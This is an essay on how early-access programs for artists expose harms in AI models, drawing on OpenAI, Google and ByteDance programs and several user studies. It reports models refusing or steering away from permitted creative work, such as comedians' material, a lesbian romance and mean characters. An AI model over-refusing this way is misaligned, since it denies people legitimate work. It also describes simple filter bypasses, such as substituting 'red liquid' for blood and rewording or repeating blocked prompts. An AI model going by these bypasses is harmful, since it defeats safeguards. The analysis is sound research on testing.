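# Early-access programs for artists as a way of finding harms in AI models

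## What early-access programs for artists are, and where they came from

In an early-access program, an AI company lets chosen outsiders use a model before its general release. Programs for artists mostly involve illustrators, designers, musicians and filmmakers, and the models generate pictures, video or virtual worlds that a user can move through. Companies run these programs mainly to get feedback on the product and to have good work to show at launch. But people who spend weeks making things with an unfinished model also run into its faults, some of them harmful. The model may sexualize a woman in a scene that didn't call for it, or produce the face of a celebrity the user didn't name. Both faults appeared in an early version of the image generator DALL·E 3, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

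### Who gets in before release

Labs give early access to creative users, general trusted testers and red teamers, and the differences between these groups affect what each is likely to find. OpenAI made the clearest distinction in February 2024, when it announced Sora, its text-to-video model. It gave red teamers access "to assess critical areas for harms or risks", and gave visual artists, designers and filmmakers access to get their advice on making the tool useful.

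Red teaming is organized testing in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", and that structure is the main difference between red teaming and an artist's ordinary use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company sets up such a campaign. Staff first decide which risks to investigate and what expertise they need. They then choose which version of the model to give the testers, which may have all, some or none of its protections. The testers receive instructions and usually record the prompt, the output, the category of harm and a severity rating in a set format. A company's own employees can also do red teaming, and software can generate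 attacks automatically, but the closest counterpart to an artist with early access is the external red teamer, an outsider whom the lab recruits to test the model.

This kind of testing finds problems that ordinary use might not. Red teamers working on the DALL·E models found that harmless words could replace forbidden ones. For example, someone who wanted a picture of blood could ask for "red liquid" and get past a filter that checked only the text.

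An artist with early access has no such brief. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to AI Overlords and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* (November 2024) reproduced a statement in which OpenAI said its Sora artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. They were trying to make films, and any harm they came across was incidental.

A trusted tester is someone a company gives early access because of a prior relationship or vetting, without a fixed testing task. Some trusted testers are artists, but many are not. Google DeepMind gave Genie 3, a "world model" that generates an environment in real time as the user moves around in it, to testers "from across industries and domains" (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). The term describes how testers got access, so it doesn't indicate whether they will look for problems.

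The groups are less distinct in practice. Some of the Sora artists wrote in an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, that they had been promised access as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They felt that OpenAI was instead using them for "art washing", which means using artists' participation to improve its image. OpenAI's announcement had assigned the red teaming to other people. Either the company described the role differently to the artists, or the artists took it to be wider than OpenAI intended.

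Early access is usually one step in a staged release, in which a lab gradually widens access to a model and can stop or make changes between steps. Often the lab changes a safeguard, which is any measure that reduces harm from a model. Many safeguards are filters around the model. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, an OpenAI system card from April 2026, lists three layers of filters: one reads the request before generation starts, another inspects pictures that feed into the result, and the last checks the finished image before the user sees it. Other safeguards include age limits, blocked features, usage rules, visible watermarks and provenance metadata, which is information embedded in a file about how it was made. C2PA is the common standard for this metadata.

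A system card is the document in which a lab describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. The cards for DALL·E 3 and Sora each cover early access and external red teaming separately, which makes them unusually helpful for comparing the two practices. But OpenAI wrote the cards and chose which findings to include, and readers can't tell what it left out.

### The DALL·E 2 preview

The clearest origin for these programs is DALL·E 2, the image generator that OpenAI previewed in April 2022. OpenAI's external red teaming began with the same model, as Ahmad and colleagues note. In February 2022, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system. One of their main suggestions was to open it only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed. Soon after the launch, about 400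 people could use DALL·E 2, all for non-commercial purposes. They were OpenAI employees and board members, and academics and creative people the company had handpicked.

So the early-access stage was a result of formal testing. Vox did not report the red team's reasons, but OpenAI already knew of faults that it could not fix just by filtering. The model reproduced gender and racial stereotypes when users asked for images of lawyers or flight attendants. When researchers removed sexual content from the training data to protect women from harm, the model generated fewer images of women in general.

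OpenAI had outsiders test DALL·E 2 before it gave others access, which was also new for the company. It had released GPT-3, its earlier text generator, to a limited group of vetted developers and businesses while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox the year before DALL·E 2 came out that "maybe that should change for future models". The first users of DALL·E 2 could not build a business on it.

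The red team's advice explains why OpenAI restricted access better than it explains why OpenAI let anyone in at all. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research at the time, gave Vox two reasons for letting people in. A lab cannot predict everything that will go wrong, so it is "valuable to get in contact with reality", and some of the researchers could see rivals catching up. Vox's writer was not persuaded by the first reason, given how many of the problems were already familiar. I think that objection has some force for problems like stereotyped depictions of lawyers, but much less for problems that only show up in somebody's actual project.

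The counts of those first users differ. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) later gave the number as "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". Vox's count of 400 included staff and board members, which may explain the difference, though neither source gives a breakdown. Vox also relied on OpenAI's risk document and interviews with OpenAI employees, so its account is not fully independent of the company.

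OpenAI then widened access in steps. On 18 May 2022 it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). The beta followed in July. By September, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist, more than 1.5 million people were using the model. OpenAI calls this sequence "phased deployment based on learning" on its main page for the model, *DALL·E 2*.

Safety was an explicit purpose of the preview. Jang wrote that trusted users were there to help OpenAI learn about the model's "capabilities and limitations", and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* lists artists among the people the company had worked with "to learn about risks". *DALL·E 2: Extending creativity* (2022), which OpenAI published the same month, describes the company's artists differently, crediting them with finding new uses for DALL·E and shaping decisions about its features. By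 then there were more than 3,000 of them, from more than 118 countries.

### Later programs

OpenAI kept an early-access stage for DALL·E 3 in 2023 and studied its first users' requests for signs of particular risks, such as images of public figures. But the February 2024 announcement of Sora gave the artists with early access no safety role, and neither did OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a post from that March about how the model might help with creative work. In a November 2024 statement to the press, after artists had leaked access to the model, OpenAI credited the artists in the program with "helping prioritize new features and safeguards". OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published the following month, reported that more than 300 early users had made over 500,000 requests, and that this data had improved the model's "adherence to safety protocols".

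These accounts can all be true, since a lab may learn things about safety that it did not set out to learn. But the February wording is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the artists when it gave them access, because OpenAI made the later statements while answering critics or launching a product.

Google's programs put more emphasis on use. When Rivas and colleagues announced Project Genie, a prototype that opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States, they praised the worlds that earlier testers had built. Under a heading about building responsibly, they listed weak physics, characters that are hard to control and a 60-second limit, which are product shortcomings more than harms. But their post is a launch announcement, so it doesn't show what Google told its testers in August 2025.

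Google repeated the sequence faster in autumn 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October. Only select trusted testers had access at first, as Gangwar (2026) reported the next day in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to eligible subscribers on 18 November, about three weeks after the first announcement. The same step had taken more than five months for Genie 3. Testers may have had Genie 4 before Google announced it, so the testing period may have been longer than three weeks. If not, testers had little time to find problems, and Google had even less time to fix them.

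At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, it is hard to tell a test from a release. Trivium China's *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) described a quiet weekend rollout of the video model Seedance 2.0 to a limited group, which PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) identified as a few select users of Jimeng, ByteDance's AI video platform. On 12 February, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* that the model was still in limited testing. Yet ByteDance's own paper, *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026), dates the official release in China to early February.

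| Start | Program | Who got in | Purpose in the lab's words | Safety a stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DALL·E 3 early access (OpenAI) | A small number of alpha users and trusted users | OpenAI: "to gain insight into real world uses and performance of the model" | Yes, through analysis of risk areas |
| February 2024 | Sora (OpenAI) | Visual artists, designers, filmmakers; red teamers separately | OpenAI, on the artists: "how to advance the model to be most helpful for creative professionals" | For red teamers; for artists only in later accounts |
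| August 2025 | Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | Trusted testers from many fields | Rivas and colleagues, looking back: testers "uncovered entirely new ways to use it" | Not in that later account |
| January 2026 | Project Genie (Google) | Adult Google AI Ultra subscribers in the US | Rivas and colleagues: "to better understand how people will use world models" | No |
| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | A few Jimeng users, according to PetaPixel | Unclear | Unclear |
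| October 2026 | Genie 4 (Google DeepMind) | Select trusted testers, according to Gangwar | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI published more about its artists for Sora than for any other product. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would shut down the Sora app, website and developer interface. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up scarce computing power as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. Downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. A deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion ended before any money was paid. None of the reported reasons for the closure is a safety finding. The closure makes OpenAI's claims harder to check, because without a working product outsiders cannot try the prompts that its safeguards were supposed to stop.

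### From admission to decision

An artist's discovery can change a model only after four steps. The first is admission, when the lab chooses who gets in and on what terms. The second is use, when the artist works with the model and finds a problem. The problem may be harmful output, such as likeness misuse (generating a real person's face, body or voice without consent), or over-refusal, where the system blocks a legitimate request.

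At the report step, the lab has to learn of the problem. A careful tester might send a flaw report, which gives the steps to reproduce the problem and judges its severity in a structured form. The lab can also find the problem itself in its usage logs, which record testers' prompts, outputs and blocked requests, so an artist can contribute to a finding without noticing anything wrong. OpenAI used more than 100,000 requests from the DALL·E 3 trial in this way.

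The lab decides whether to add a safeguard, hold back a feature, delay the next stage of the release or change nothing. It can also loosen a safeguard, as OpenAI did for paying Sora users after artists explained how a visible watermark interfered with their work.

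## Who is admitted and what they agree to

Labs admit people to early-access programs by invitation, by application or from a waitlist, as OpenAI later did for DALL·E 2. OpenAI invited the artists in its Sora program, according to *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. A waitlist can admit people the company has never heard of, so it should lead to more varied uses of the model than invitations do, and so expose more varied faults.

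### How labs choose

Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools, is fairly open about what it looks for. When it started its Creative Partners Program in 2023, the application form asked for a portfolio and social media accounts, according to VentureBeat's *Runway announces Creative Partners Program giving select users unlimited plans, new features*. A spokesperson said that anyone in the world could apply and that Runway wanted creators "using AI tools and techniques to push the boundaries of creativity". The program's web page, *Showcasing future-shaping creative minds*, describes members as "handpicked by the Runway team".

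Those criteria favor people who already like the technology and know how to use it. Skilled users may find faults that a beginner's prompts would not expose. But they are also used to discarding bad results, and may treat a disturbing one as just another failed attempt.

Where testers live also affects which harms they notice. When Google expanded its trusted tester program for AI in Gmail and Google Docs more than tenfold, it still admitted only users in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Google wants you to help sculpt the future of AI*. If an image model got Nigerian weddings badly wrong, a US-only group could easily miss it. OpenAI did much better by drawing its early Sora users from more than 60 countries, though its system card doesn't say how many came from each.

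All of this produces selection bias. The program favors some kinds of people as testers, and they find different things than a wider group would. For example, an actor who objects to AI video is unlikely to be in the program. If her face appears in thousands of film stills online, a video model might give it to a background character. She would recognize herself at once and know that she had never consented, but the filmmaker using the model could easily see a stranger. The Sora artists made a similar point in their letter. They wrote that they were not against AI as a tool for art, and that if they had been, "we probably wouldn't have been invited to this program". This is a plausible guess, though it comes from people who were admitted.

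Selection also affects the statistics labs publish. In May 2022 Jang reported that flagged images made up less than 0.05% of the DALL·E 2 images users had downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations of OpenAI's content policy. Users had made just over 3 million images by then, so even if they had downloaded every one, reviewers would have confirmed at most about 450 violations. But OpenAI had picked these users because it trusted them, so the flagged share is a poor guide to what the public would do. It also leaves out any disturbing images that artists saw but didn't download or share.

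### The version testers get

Testers can find only the faults of the version they are given. OpenAI gave its first DALL·E 3 users an early prototype, some through ChatGPT and some through the chat platform Discord. After seeing what the prototype produced, OpenAI added several safeguards against pictures of public figures, so these users had a less protected model than the public later got. Such a prototype is useful for finding harmful output, but a version close to release is better for finding over-refusal because most of the filters are in place by then.

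OpenAI described the versions of Sora that red teamers tested, but its system card doesn't specify which version artists used. Red teamers tested a model without its production safeguards in early 2024, and from September they tested the product as OpenAI added and revised its protections. The best outside evidence about the artists' version is developer Tibor Blaho's analysis of code that artists leaked in November 2024. It suggested that the code ran a variant called "turbo", according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), but it didn't show which filters were on. If an artist never saw a sexualized character, the model may not have generated one, or a filter may have blocked the video.

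Labs sometimes switch off the riskiest features for early users. OpenAI first offered Sora 2 by limited invitation and, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*, restricted video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people. These restrictions made it harder for an early user to animate a photograph of a neighbor, but they also meant early users could learn little about how the other safeguards would handle such a photograph.

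Test products may also change without notice, according to the *Pre-General Availability Program Agreement* from Google Cloud, Google's business computing division. A tester who can't reproduce yesterday's fault may not know whether Google fixed it or whether it is intermittent. Google wrote this agreement for business customers, not filmmakers, but it at least shows what a large lab asks of people who use unfinished products.

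### What Sora's artists agreed to

Neither OpenAI nor the protesting artists published the agreement behind the Sora program. The public evidence is the artists' letter and OpenAI's reply to the press, which The Decoder and Goldman (2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*) covered.

| Term | The artists' letter | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hundreds of artists did unpaid "bug testing, feedback and experimental work" | Participation was voluntary, with no duty to give feedback or use the tool |
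| Reward | Free, unlimited access, and a competition offering a few artists a screening and "minimal compensation" | Free access, with support through grants, events and other programs |
| Sharing | OpenAI had to approve every output first | No reported answer on approval |
| Other duties | None mentioned | Responsible use, and no disclosure of confidential details during development |

Both accounts of the work can be true, since nobody had to test anything and hundreds of people apparently did so for free. Whether that was fair is a separate question from what the program could find. Because OpenAI had no right to expect a report, an artist could see something alarming and move on to the next shot. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the model was safe.

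The disagreement about sharing is harder to settle. OpenAI may have regarded prior approval as part of confidentiality, in which case both sides described the same rule. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* pointed out that OpenAI did not specify what "responsible use" and "confidential information" covered, which an artist who found a harm would have needed to know. If Sora put a real politician into a scene without the artist asking for it, and the video counted as confidential, the artist could tell OpenAI but not the politician. If "responsible use" ruled out violent prompts, someone making a war film would have had to avoid the scenes most likely to show where the filters failed.

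### Rules on sharing results

Prior approval can prevent harm by letting a reviewer stop a deceptive clip before anyone posts it, but it also lets the reviewer stop a clip that makes the model look bad. Neither the letter nor the coverage by Goldman and The Decoder gives an example of a video that OpenAI refused to approve, so it isn't clear how the company used this power. The public saw very little of Sora, though. According to Goldman, OpenAI released only occasional demo videos between the February 2024 announcement and the leak.

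Limits on sharing matter most for faults that are rare or that show up only as a pattern. Sora's early users made an average of roughly 1,700 requests each. If a fault occurred once in every 10,000 requests, the group would have met it about 50 times, but an artist who made the average number of requests would have had only about a 15% chance of seeing it, and it would have looked like a fluke to those who did. OpenAI could have searched its usage logs for the other cases, while outsiders would have needed the artists to post their results.

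OpenAI's rule about faces in DALL·E 2 raised the same problem. During the preview, the company asked early users not to share photorealistic images with faces, and to flag problematic images. Jang described this as a precaution while OpenAI worked on biases the model had inherited from its training data. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the practice had limited potential harm, but the post included no measurements of the effect.

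Keeping realistic faces off social media can make deception harder, because such images can pass for photographs, and it can stop stereotyped pictures of people from spreading. The rule also makes bias harder for outsiders to detect, since much of the evidence is in pictures of faces. One picture of a white male lawyer doesn't show bias, but a pattern is visible if fifty people ask for a lawyer and almost all of them get a white man. To notice this, outsiders would have to see many of the pictures together. OpenAI had access to its users' images, but outsiders could see only what users were able to share. When Vox wrote about the model's stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants, it took both examples from OpenAI's risk document.

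The rule didn't hide paintings or cartoons of people, and OpenAI soon lifted it, at some point between Jang's post of 18 May 2022 and the beta that July. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes an email in which the company told testers that two new safeguards had made the change possible. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, where it had previously blocked only political figures. It also stopped users from uploading a human face to generate similar ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* also attributed the change to these safeguards against misleading content.

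Neither safeguard affects how the model depicts a lawyer, even though Jang had given bias as the reason for the rule. OpenAI worked on bias separately, and its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* credits early users with flagging sensitive and biased images, which helped the company develop and evaluate a new mitigation. So while the rule was in force, testers could show OpenAI a biased set of realistic faces but were not supposed to show it to anyone else.

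Google's public terms for business customers were broader. The April version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), which Google has since replaced, allowed customers to use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, and barred them from disclosing its output to a third party without Google's written permission. Google exempted a list of models on its developer platform, including the image generator Gemini 3 Pro Image and the video generator Veo 3.1 Lite, so the ban did not cover some of the tools that artists would most want to use.

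The preview terms also apply to Google Cloud's trusted testers for Gemini, its family of AI models. Customers who join that program let Google use their prompts and outputs to diagnose problems, though they can opt out later (Google Cloud, 2024). A tester may still need Google's permission to show the same output to an outside researcher.

Google does not appear to have published the terms that Genie's trusted testers agree to, or the terms for Flow Sessions, a program for artists who use its filmmaking tool Flow. Runway's page for its creative partners has no contract text either.

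### Pay

Where details are public, artists mostly receive access instead of wages. Runway's first creative partners got a million credits, which customers spend to generate video. At the time, its $76-a-month plan included 2,250 credits a month, plus unlimited use of a slower mode. Members now get a free subscription to the Max plan, and Runway requires no specific time commitment. *We're introducing Flow Sessions and our first filmmaker in residence* (Doyle, 2025) lists mentoring, AI education and unlimited use of Flow as benefits of Flow Sessions, and mentions no fee.

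Free access probably helps testers run into faults. A tester who pays for each clip has a reason to stop at the first usable one, but with unlimited access they can make a hundred and may see a rare failure. Testers aren't compensated by free access for the duller work that follows, such as rerunning the prompt and writing a flaw report, so an artist with a film to finish may reasonably skip it.

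Restrictions on commercial use also affect what testers try. During the preview, OpenAI banned commercial use of DALL·E 2 images, so an illustrator had little reason to try the model on a real commission and discover what went wrong. The company lifted the ban with the July 2022 beta, including for images made in the preview, and users told it they planned to illustrate children's books and draw storyboards for films.

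### How access ends

A DALL·E 2 user could lose their account for a confirmed policy violation. This gave artists a good reason not to do what red teamers do, such as trying a gory or sexual prompt to see whether the filter worked.

Testers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI paused Sora for every artist in the program about three hours after some of them leaked it. Google Cloud can suspend a business tester at any time, and promises to explain why only if that is "reasonably practicable". When the agreement ends, Google can ask the customer to return or destroy any confidential information it disclosed. The agreement doesn't specify whether this includes outputs the customer saved. A tester who has lost access and kept no copies can't support a description of a fault with an example.

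Flow Sessions runs for a fixed six weeks, according to Google's *Take a look at short films created by our latest group* (2026), which marks the end of the fourth cohort. That November, Doyle announced a music counterpart in *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions* (2026). Flow was already available to customers when the sessions began, so artists can still use it after they leave to check what they saw. Artists testing an unreleased model have to wait for its general release, and by then the lab may have changed it.

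## What creative work brings to light in a model

Suppose a filmmaker is using an unreleased video model to make a short film about a murder. She needs a body on the floor, a female detective who looks sixty, and the same two faces across thirty shots. A red teamer testing for gore might also ask for the body and would learn whether the filter allows it, but would have little reason to ask for thirty shots of the same woman. Because the filmmaker needs those shots, she may also learn that the filter allows the body in one shot and blocks it in the next, or that the detective looks younger whenever she faces the camera.

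### Everyday algorithm auditing

Researchers were studying discoveries like these before image generators became common. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues used the title phrase for the ways ordinary users notice and investigate harmful behavior in automated systems during day-to-day use. One of their main examples is the tool Twitter used to crop pictures for previews, which Twitter said it had tested for bias before using. A user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague to show that Zoom had failed to recognize the colleague's face, and Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out. Other users tried the tool on their own pictures, and Twitter eventually committed to changing how it cropped images.

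Experts can miss such faults because they may appear only in settings the experts didn't imagine, or because the experts may lack the background to recognize them. In one case that Shen and colleagues cite, a team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error that a Muslim user could spot without technical knowledge.

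Users also test a system better when they can compare findings. Hotel guests on Booking.com found that if they gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, it still scored 2.5 out of 10. The site gave them no way to talk to each other, so each guest tested the scoring alone, and the case got little publicity. Booking.com later changed its system. Limits on sharing can isolate artists with early access in the same way.

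Shen and colleagues chose cases in which users had found a problem, so their work shows that everyday auditing can succeed but not how often it does. Their cases also involve released products with enormous numbers of users, who cover far more situations than a few hundred artists will.

### Why artists may notice more

Artists have some habits that make up for their small numbers, and the most useful is probably making many versions of one idea. An illustrator who makes forty versions of a family dinner has unintentionally run a small test for bias. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight artists and hobbyists and surveyed another 159 people for *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, and found that participants commonly learn image tools by experimenting on their own.

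*WeAudit* (2025) gives some evidence that comparing images exposes a model's faults. The researchers built a website for finding harms in the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 45 university students used it to write 164 reports. About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student thought the images of "Pakistani people" were fine until they saw the images of "Indian people", which were much better. The website had a page for side-by-side comparison, so the 74% probably overstates how often people would compare prompts unaided. But several students noticed harms when they scrolled back through their earlier images, which any artist might do when choosing what to keep.

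Artists are also trained to notice how a picture represents its subject. They often work on violence, sex and politics, which labs tend to filter most strictly, so a novelist writing about an abusive marriage is much more likely to run into a filter's mistakes than someone making a birthday card.

### Thirteen queer artists and DALL·E 3

The most detailed evidence on artists comes from *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 queer artists in the United States unlimited access to GPT-4 (OpenAI's text model) and DALL·E 3 for five weeks. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and a crochet artist. Each week the researchers held two online workshops with the same content, and each artist could attend one. In three of the weeks, the artists also made slides on a set theme, such as their experiences with the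 models. They received $15 per workshop and $5 per set of slides.

OpenAI had already released both models, so this wasn't an early-access program. It was similar in that the artists had free use for weeks and could make what they liked. The main difference was that the researchers met them every week and asked what had gone wrong. The study was also more independent than most of the evidence on early access, although a Microsoft Research grant paid for part of it and Microsoft's cloud service supplied the models. Some of the refusals may have come from Microsoft's filters rather than OpenAI's.

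The artists tried to generate 2,092 images, and the moderation system rejected 401 of those attempts, or about 19%. This figure does not measure over-refusal, because some artists were deliberately provoking the filter, one artist made 713 of the attempts, and Taylor and colleagues did not sort the rejected requests into legitimate and harmful ones. They also lacked the space to store the images, so nobody can check what the accepted requests produced.

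Accounts of individual projects are more informative. One artist wanted a female sphinx in the style of the nineteenth-century painter Gustave Moreau, and blamed her trouble getting one on a filter that censored bare breasts. Another asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and got what he called regressive, romantic language. When he asked for something more explicit, GPT-4 refused. A third struggled to make pictures critical of the police. A fellow participant who tried an anti-police slogan estimated that one attempt in twenty produced an image, and that at best it showed people holding blank signs.

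Taylor and colleagues then looked at which words in a prompt best predicted rejection. "Female", "body", "police", "cop" and "erotic" were among the words most associated with rejected prompts, while "male", "officer" and "safe" were associated with accepted ones. This fits what the artists had said, but the researchers warn that the analysis is not a full audit of the filter. They also kept repeated prompts in the data, so one artist's favorite subject could strongly affect the list.

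By the paper's counts, 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts, or about 72%, used a prompt that appeared more than once (the paper gives 74%). The artists noticed that the same prompt could produce a picture on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Trying each prompt only once would have made the filter seem much more consistent than it was.

The study's best-known result also came from repetition. One artist entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times and got no same-sex couples. The filter blocked five of the attempts, leaving a small sample of 19 images. If one image in ten would normally show a same-sex couple, 19 images would still include none about 14% of the time. It is also unclear whether the model never generated such couples or the filter removed them. The artist alluded to the second possibility by leaving gaps on his slide for the blocked images. OpenAI could have settled both questions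 by generating a thousand images and checking what the filter blocked. But someone first had to think of trying the word, and a person looking for forbidden output probably would have had no reason to.

In other tests, the models did portray people, but the portrayals were distorted. An artist who asked for "a queer person" complained that everyone in his six images was thin, looked rich and seemed to be about 22, and that all but one wore rainbow clothing or pins. A second artist collected 18 images from the same prompt and found many rainbows but almost no feminine people. GPT-4 kept writing love poems in which the lovers sounded ashamed, even after the artist using it told it to leave the shame out.

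Some complaints were about style, which safety tests rarely cover. DALL·E 3 tended to produce symmetrical, polished and cheerful pictures, and one artist got butterflies in an image of a tornado. For a Native American artist this was more than a matter of taste, because the model couldn't depict art from his culture. He wanted pots like those of Juan Quezada, whose Mata Ortiz pottery is highly asymmetrical, but the model kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns even when he asked for none. Artists elsewhere have also objected to this tidiness. Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, in *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, held a workshop with 15 artists from 10 countries, some of whom thought that engineers harmed image models by removing their glitches.

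This study is limited as evidence about creative work because most of the participants, Taylor and colleagues write, seemed mainly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them. They reworded blocked requests, repeated them, and used GPT-4 to help write prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited these workarounds when the researchers wrote up the study. Much of what the participants did was closer to volunteer red teaming than to making art, and a group of commercial illustrators might have found less.

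The crochet artist's experience is probably a better example of what ordinary work can expose without anyone trying to break the model. They wanted reference photos of minotaurs, clowns and knights, which DALL·E 3 did well, but they had a harder time generating women than men.

### Comedians and moderation

An earlier study found similar problems with text. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran three-hour workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. The models were all public and are now several generations old.

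The comedians gave the tools a mean score of 54.6 out of 100 on a standard index of how well software supports creative work, where 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent. The discussions revealed more about harm than this score, which measures usefulness. One comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about fostering "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant pointed out that the model had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. The chatbot treated a comedian who writes dark material as a suicide risk and stopped helping. Someone else couldn't use the words "white supremacy" and had to find another way to make the point.

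The participants concluded that moderation was erasing minority viewpoints, often in the name of protecting minorities. Mirowski and colleagues had expected this complaint before the study and asked about moderation directly, so it isn't surprising that it came up. The contrast between the two monologues is harder to attribute to leading questions, but it is a single comparison, and a chatbot's responses vary from one attempt to the next.

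Some of the comedians argued that writers don't need filters, because they throw away offensive material before anyone else sees it. Most writers do, but a chatbot has little evidence of whether a joke about Asian women is for an Asian comedian's show or for harassing a colleague. The researchers also see missing context as the main difficulty, and suggest that communities could agree on their own standards for a model instead of one standard applying to everybody. That would help the comedian, but a lab would still have to decide who belongs to the community and what to do when its members disagree.

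Later work suggests the complaint was not limited to comedians. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined commercial moderation tools, which other companies use to screen text, and found that they over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups. The DALL·E 3 study then found much the same pattern in images. Neither study tested the models artists use in late 2026, so they don't show how much of the problem remains.

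### Writers who used unreleased models

Google's Wordcraft Writers Workshop was closer to an early-access program. Wordcraft was a text editor built on LaMDA, a Google language model, and neither was open to the public at the time, according to The Decoder's *AI language tools for professional writers*. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers commissioned 13 published writers to use it for eight weeks and each write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The researchers deliberately gave no tutorial. They interviewed each writer twice and asked for a journal that noted anything "surprising, problematic, or otherwise noteworthy".

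The writers found stereotypes, erasure and excessive caution without anyone assigning them those topics. When Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance, Wordcraft kept suggesting that she add a man or have the two women talk about friendship. Wole Talabi found that the tool tended to write in a male voice if the prompt didn't specify a gender. Michelle Taransky found it "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". Nearly all of the writers had said beforehand that they were curious about how the model would handle marginalized groups, so they didn't find these problems entirely by accident.

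Ippolito and colleagues trace LaMDA's reluctance to write mean characters to its training. Its developers had used conversations that people had labeled as safe and sensible, which suits a chatbot but prepares a model poorly for writing villains. Google Research's workshop website also acknowledged that LaMDA's safety features could be limiting. This admission is fairly credible because a lab has little reason to invent a weakness in its own model, even though outsiders couldn't access LaMDA to repeat the writers' experiments.

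One minor fault was visible only across the whole group of writers. Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for all 13 writers' stories. The name came from examples the researchers had written into the tool's hidden instructions.

Three of the writers, two of whom had already been using text generators in their own writing, said they were seriously concerned about not knowing where Wordcraft's suggestions came from. Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (2026) reported that the participants had been under strict nondisclosure agreements and that some had not understood how the tool worked. Eugenia Triantafyllou said she hadn't known that Google had trained the model on copyrighted material, and had thought of Wordcraft as something like an old-fashioned character-name generator. A tester who doesn't know that a model was trained on other people's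 books is unlikely to check whether it copies them.

Engadget spoke to participants because other authors had learned of the study that August and some were threatening to boycott everyone who took part. Triantafyllou said she would never join a similar study today. If other writers come to feel the same way, labs may find it harder to recruit skeptics.

DeepMind's study of Dramatron was shorter and more focused on the tool. Dramatron writes a script in steps from a one- or two-sentence summary of the story. It ran on Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had not released. For *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) paid 15 theater and film professionals £100 an hour to write with Dramatron in two-hour sessions.

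Many participants noticed sexism or ageism. Two playwrights working together pointed out that both protagonists in their script were men and all the supporting characters were women. Another participant said that the female character was always upset and, unlike the men, didn't want anything. Dramatists notice such things, but a test that searched the script for insults would have missed them because the problem was which characters had goals.

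Participants also worried about plagiarism. The researchers had identified both bias and copyright as risks before the study, so the professionals mostly gave them examples of known problems. Mirowski and colleagues changed Dramatron between sessions, and their list of changes includes one to reduce plagiarism in titles but none to address stereotypes. The likely reason is that they were editing the tool's instructions, which can change how it writes titles within an afternoon, while the stereotypes probably came from the training data.

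Artists can also hide a fault by working around it. One Dramatron participant recalled that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, could produce bigoted characters when given certain names, so their group switched to invented names that suggested no gender or ethnicity. This solved the problem for the show, but unless someone told OpenAI, its staff would have seen only the unusual names and not the reason for them.

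### What creative users find and what they miss

These studies support a rough classification, which describes tendencies. The evidence is much better for the first three rows than for the others. "Stereotypes" here means distorted pictures of a group, and "erasure" means leaving the group out.

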